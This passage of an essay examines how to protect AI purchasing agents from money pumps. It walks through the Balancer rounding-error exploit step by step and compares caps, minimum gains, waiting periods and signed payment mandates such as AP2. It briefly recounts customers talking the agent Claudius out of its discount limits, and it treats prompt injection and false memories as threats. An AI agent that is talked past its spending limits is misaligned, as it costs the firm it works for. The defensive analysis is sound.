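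Balancer's code adjusted token amounts for their exchange rate before calculating a price, and it always rounded the result down. If a trader specified the amount he wanted to take out, the pool could therefore price a smaller amount and charge him too little. Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025) reproduces a code comment that describes the expected effect as minimal.

The rounding error was minimal on swaps of ordinary size but large on tiny ones. Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), of the security firm OpenZeppelin, give the example of a swap for 17 of a token's smallest units. At an exchange rate of about 1.058, this should count as 17.99 units, but the code rounded it down to 17, a shortfall of more than 5 percent. On 17 whole tokens, each made of a billion billion units, the loss from rounding is negligible.

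The attacker therefore had to make the pool tiny first. He traded the pool's own shares for its tokens until almost none were left. He didn't need to own any shares, because Balancer let traders owe them until the end of a batch of swaps. He then repeated a group of three swaps. The first moved the balance to where rounding would have the largest effect, the second took out 17 of the 18 remaining units, and the third swapped back. Each round slightly lowered *D*, and with it the price of a share. Finally, he bought back the shares he owed at the reduced price and kept the difference.

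Small loops added up, but they were profitable only because the attacker had shrunk the pool first. Barda, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *How an Attacker Drained $128M from Balancer Through Rounding Error Exploitation*, count more than 65 small swaps in a single attack and call the loss on each one negligible. BlockSec's *In-Depth Analysis* (2025) examines another attack, which had 25 rounds of three swaps, and reports that Balancer's preliminary findings confirm rounding as the cause.

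Estimates of the loss range from $120 million to $128.64 million, probably because analysts counted different networks and different copies of Balancer's code. According to ForkLog, one project recovered about $19 million worth of its token.

Under the price-list test, the pool accepted slightly less than the difference in prices. An agent that overpays by at most *e* per swap loses at most *n* times *e* over *n* swaps, and this bound grows without limit if the dealer can keep trading. A swap fee larger than *e* would prevent the loss, but Balancer's fee was a percentage, so it shrank with the trades. In the attack that Barda and colleagues traced, the fee fell from 0.414 of a token to three of its smallest units.

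The pools had passed several reviews. In 2021, the security firm Trail of Bits reported the same kind of rounding problem in another type of Balancer pool, but couldn't tell whether anyone could exploit it. Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) explains that the firm's 2022 review of the pools that attackers later drained left out the code that did the arithmetic. Certora also reviewed Balancer in 2022 and proved, among other things, that nobody could create shares without adding assets. In hindsight, Certora thinks it should have checked that swapping one token for another and back never leaves a trader with more than they started with.

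A firm could run the same check on its purchasing agent, including on very small trades, before giving it any money. A program can list every loop of two or three swaps and add up what the agent would pay.

### Caps, minimum gains and waiting periods

A firm may not want to write a full price list, because that forces it to rank options it has never compared. A looser rule can limit the losses instead. Trail of Bits recommends delays, a way to pause trading and limits on how fast money can leave, as a second defence against unforeseen failures. Balancer couldn't pause the affected pools, and BlockSec thinks this allowed many copycat attacks.

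A spending cap is the simplest limit. A cap on each payment needs no memory, but a dealer can take any number of payments that each fall under it. A cap on the total needs a running count, unless the firm puts a fixed sum in an account each month and lets the agent spend only from that. The balance then shows how much is left. But if the agent can also swap goods, the account limits only how much cash it loses, and a dealer could still leave it with worse goods.

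An agent with a minimum gain refuses any swap that isn't worth at least a set amount more to it than the fee. Suppose the professor would pay up to $20 for each swap in her loop. With a minimum gain of $15, the dean can charge her only $5 a swap, but he can do so indefinitely. With a minimum gain of $20, he can't charge her anything. In general, a minimum gain stops every loop if it is at least as large as the average amount the agent would pay per swap in its worst loop. Karp's algorithm, which finds the worst loop in shopping records, can also calculate this average for an agent.

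The post *Intransitive Preferences You Can't Pump* considers an agent whose preferences are circular but so weak that even the smallest possible payment is more than it would pay for any one swap. Such an agent loses nothing and is, in practice, almost indistinguishable from an indifferent one. Requiring a minimum gain from each swap deliberately creates the same situation. Without that minimum, an agent can't count on its preferences being too weak to charge for, because the smallest possible payment is shrinking. Biometric Update's *Market for agentic commerce keeps growing, outpacing rails* describes a new payment system for agents that handles amounts as small as $0.000001. At that fee, a dealer could make $1 from a million swaps.

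A minimum gain can also block a series of small improvements. If each of eleven swaps would improve the agent's position by $1, a minimum gain of $2 blocks all eleven, although the agent would accept a single swap straight to the last option.

A waiting period limits how often the agent can trade. The agent needs to know only the date of its last swap, which it could read from the contract it holds. The delay also gives the principal time to notice a problem. In the Balancer attack, all the swaps happened in one transaction, so nobody could step in halfway. But a waiting period rules out short-lived offers, such as concert tickets that sell out in minutes.

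The table assumes that the dean offers the professor one swap a day for 30 days and always charges as much as he can.

| Rule | Dean's takings | What the agent has to remember | Good trades it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $600 | Nothing | None |
| Spend at most $100 a month | $100 | The amount left | Anything after the money runs out |
| Minimum gain of $15 | $150 | Nothing | Swaps worth less than $15 |
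| Minimum gain of $20 | $0 | Nothing | Swaps worth less than $20 |
| One swap a week | $100 | Date of the last swap | Offers that expire sooner |
| Prices of $40 for A, $20 for B and $0 for C | $0 | Nothing | The free swap of A for C |

The price list is clearly best for the professor, because it blocks only one swap and incurs no fees. A cap is much easier to set up for an agent that buys thousands of different products, and unlike a price list, it also limits losses from faulty goods and forged promises.

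### Limits that others can check

A cap is no use if a customer can talk the agent out of it, as customers did with Claudius and its discount codes. The firm can avoid this by having someone other than the agent enforce the cap. Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) for this purpose in September 2025 and has since handed it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body known for its work on passkeys. According to The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance*, version 0.2 added support for purchases an agent makes while the user is away.

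AP2 relies on mandates, which are digitally signed records of what the user has authorised. Before leaving, the user signs an open mandate that sets limits. When the agent finds something to buy, it signs a closed mandate for that purchase and sends both. The seller checks the checkout mandate, which covers what the agent may buy. The firm that supplies the card or account details, the seller's payment processor and sometimes the card network check the payment mandate, which covers how much the agent may pay and to whom. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires these checks to use ordinary code, not a language model.

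AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* therefore treats every agent as a potential attacker, and the limits are meant to bound the damage if one makes a bad purchase.

A payment mandate can limit the size, recipients and dates of payments, and checking these limits requires no memory of past purchases. It can also limit the number of payments and their total, which the firms that check the payments have to track. Someone who tricks the agent into saving a false memory can't change the firms' record, and it survives when the agent's session ends. If the mandate allows one payment of up to $20 a month for a year, the dean can collect at most $240.

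None of these limits depends on what the agent already holds, so none would detect a circle of trades. AP2 lets people define new kinds of limit, so someone could add a price list. But the firm that checks the payment would need to know the agent's holdings, which it cannot learn from the mandate.

The protocol also has some practical weaknesses:

- The seller is the one who checks whether the agent may buy the item. A dishonest seller could ignore the limit, although the signed records would then count against him in a dispute.
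- The seller may learn how much the user is willing to pay. The payment processor sees the limit, and a seller may act as its own payment processor. In one of AP2's examples, the user's limit is $200 and the shoes cost $199.
- Several sessions might use the same mandate at once. AP2 tells the agent not to sign a second purchase until it has a receipt rejecting the first, but the firms that check payments may choose whether to enforce this. If 200 sessions used one $200 mandate at the same moment and nobody enforced the rule, the bill could reach $40,000.
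- The documentation defines the limit on a single payment in cents, but one of its examples gives the limit as 100.50. A programmer who misread the unit could set a limit a hundred times too high.

Other companies have announced similar schemes. Google and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent keeps a tamper-proof log of the actions a user authorised, and Ant International's Agentic Mobile Protocol lets users change or cancel a task at any time. A log helps in a dispute but doesn't stop a payment by itself. The Legal Context Protocol records the terms an agent accepts and also holds riskier purchases until a person approves them. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) points out that someone who tells an agent to book a holiday for under $3,000 has approved a budget but not each choice the agent makes.

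These schemes are new. In January, *The road to agentic commerce* (Vorniceanu, 2026) cited the research firm Forrester's view that payments by fully autonomous agents did not exist yet, and AP2 still has a pre-release version number. I have found no public record of how well such limits withstand attempts to exploit an agent.

### One rule for every copy

In the Upfront Money Pump, a resolute agent has to refuse C at node 3, so a session there needs to find the plan in its memory store. A price list makes the plan unnecessary, because the designer overrides the preference for C when writing the list. Suppose every session has a list with A at $10, B at $9 and C at $8. At node 3, a session sees that swapping A for C would lower the price of its holdings by $2, so it refuses. A session at node 2 refuses B for the same reason. A session at node 1 can therefore count on keeping A and has no reason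 to pay the dean.

The same list protects a firm with many branches. The dean could spread a circle over three branches by selling C to Leeds, B to York and A to Hull. If all three use the list, he has to pay Leeds $2 to take C and gets $1 each from York and Hull, so he gains nothing. This works for any number of branches, because the price changes cancel out if the firm as a whole ends up with the same contracts as before. The branches don't need a shared record of their trades, and it doesn't matter how many names the dean uses or whether Ash, Birch and Cedar have ever met.

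A firm's branches all need to have the same price list. If the Leeds branch prices contract A at $10 and the York branch has an updated list that prices it at $12, a dealer can buy it in Leeds and sell it in York for a $2 profit. He can keep doing this until Leeds runs out. So the firm should update every branch at once, or stop trading until the last branch has the new list. It should also sign the list, so that a false memory about the principal's preferences can't change it.

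The branches sometimes have good reason to value the same thing differently. A desk may be worth more in Hull, where the firm needs one, than in Leeds, where it has too many. The firm can safely allow this if the two prices never differ by more than the cost of moving a desk between the branches. If a dealer then buys a desk in Leeds and sells it in Hull, the firm loses no more than it would have paid to move the desk itself.

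Using one rule everywhere also means that every copy makes the same mistake. Trail of Bits counted attacks on Balancer on nine networks, and pools from other projects that had copied Balancer's code also lost money. A dealer who finds one wrong price in a firm's list can exploit it at all 200 branches on the same day.

### Prices that are out of date

The price-list test assumes that the list never changes, but a fixed list becomes wrong when market prices move. Suppose it still prices a contract at $10 when everyone else now pays $15. A dealer can buy every copy the firm owns for $10 each. The firm loses $5 on each sale, even though there is no loop of trades and each sale is fair by the agent's list.

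Automated market makers have the same problem. Suppose the pool with 1,000 tokens and $1,000 is trading at about $1 a token when the price elsewhere jumps to $4. Traders will buy from the pool until its price reaches $4, at which point it holds 500 tokens and $2,000. They will have paid $1,000 for 500 tokens worth $2,000. The pool's holdings are then worth $4,000, but would have been worth $5,000 if it had not traded.

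If the agent updates the list, for example by pricing an umbrella at $12 on wet days and $10 on dry ones, a dealer can sell it umbrellas when it rains and buy them back when it is dry. As with the desks, the firm can prevent this by limiting the price change to the cost of storing an umbrella until the next wet day. If the agent sets its prices from recent offers, a dealer can make a few high offers to push the price up and then sell to it.

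Signed limits go out of date too. A limit of $200 for a pair of shoes may be sensible today but far too high once a sale starts. AP2 recommends that an open mandate expire as soon as the agent has had reasonable time to finish its task, and its example mandates last one hour. This suits a single purchase, but a purchasing agent that works all year would need a new signature every hour. A firm would probably sign for longer periods, set lower limits, and have someone review the prices whenever the agent suddenly buys or sells much more of something than usual.
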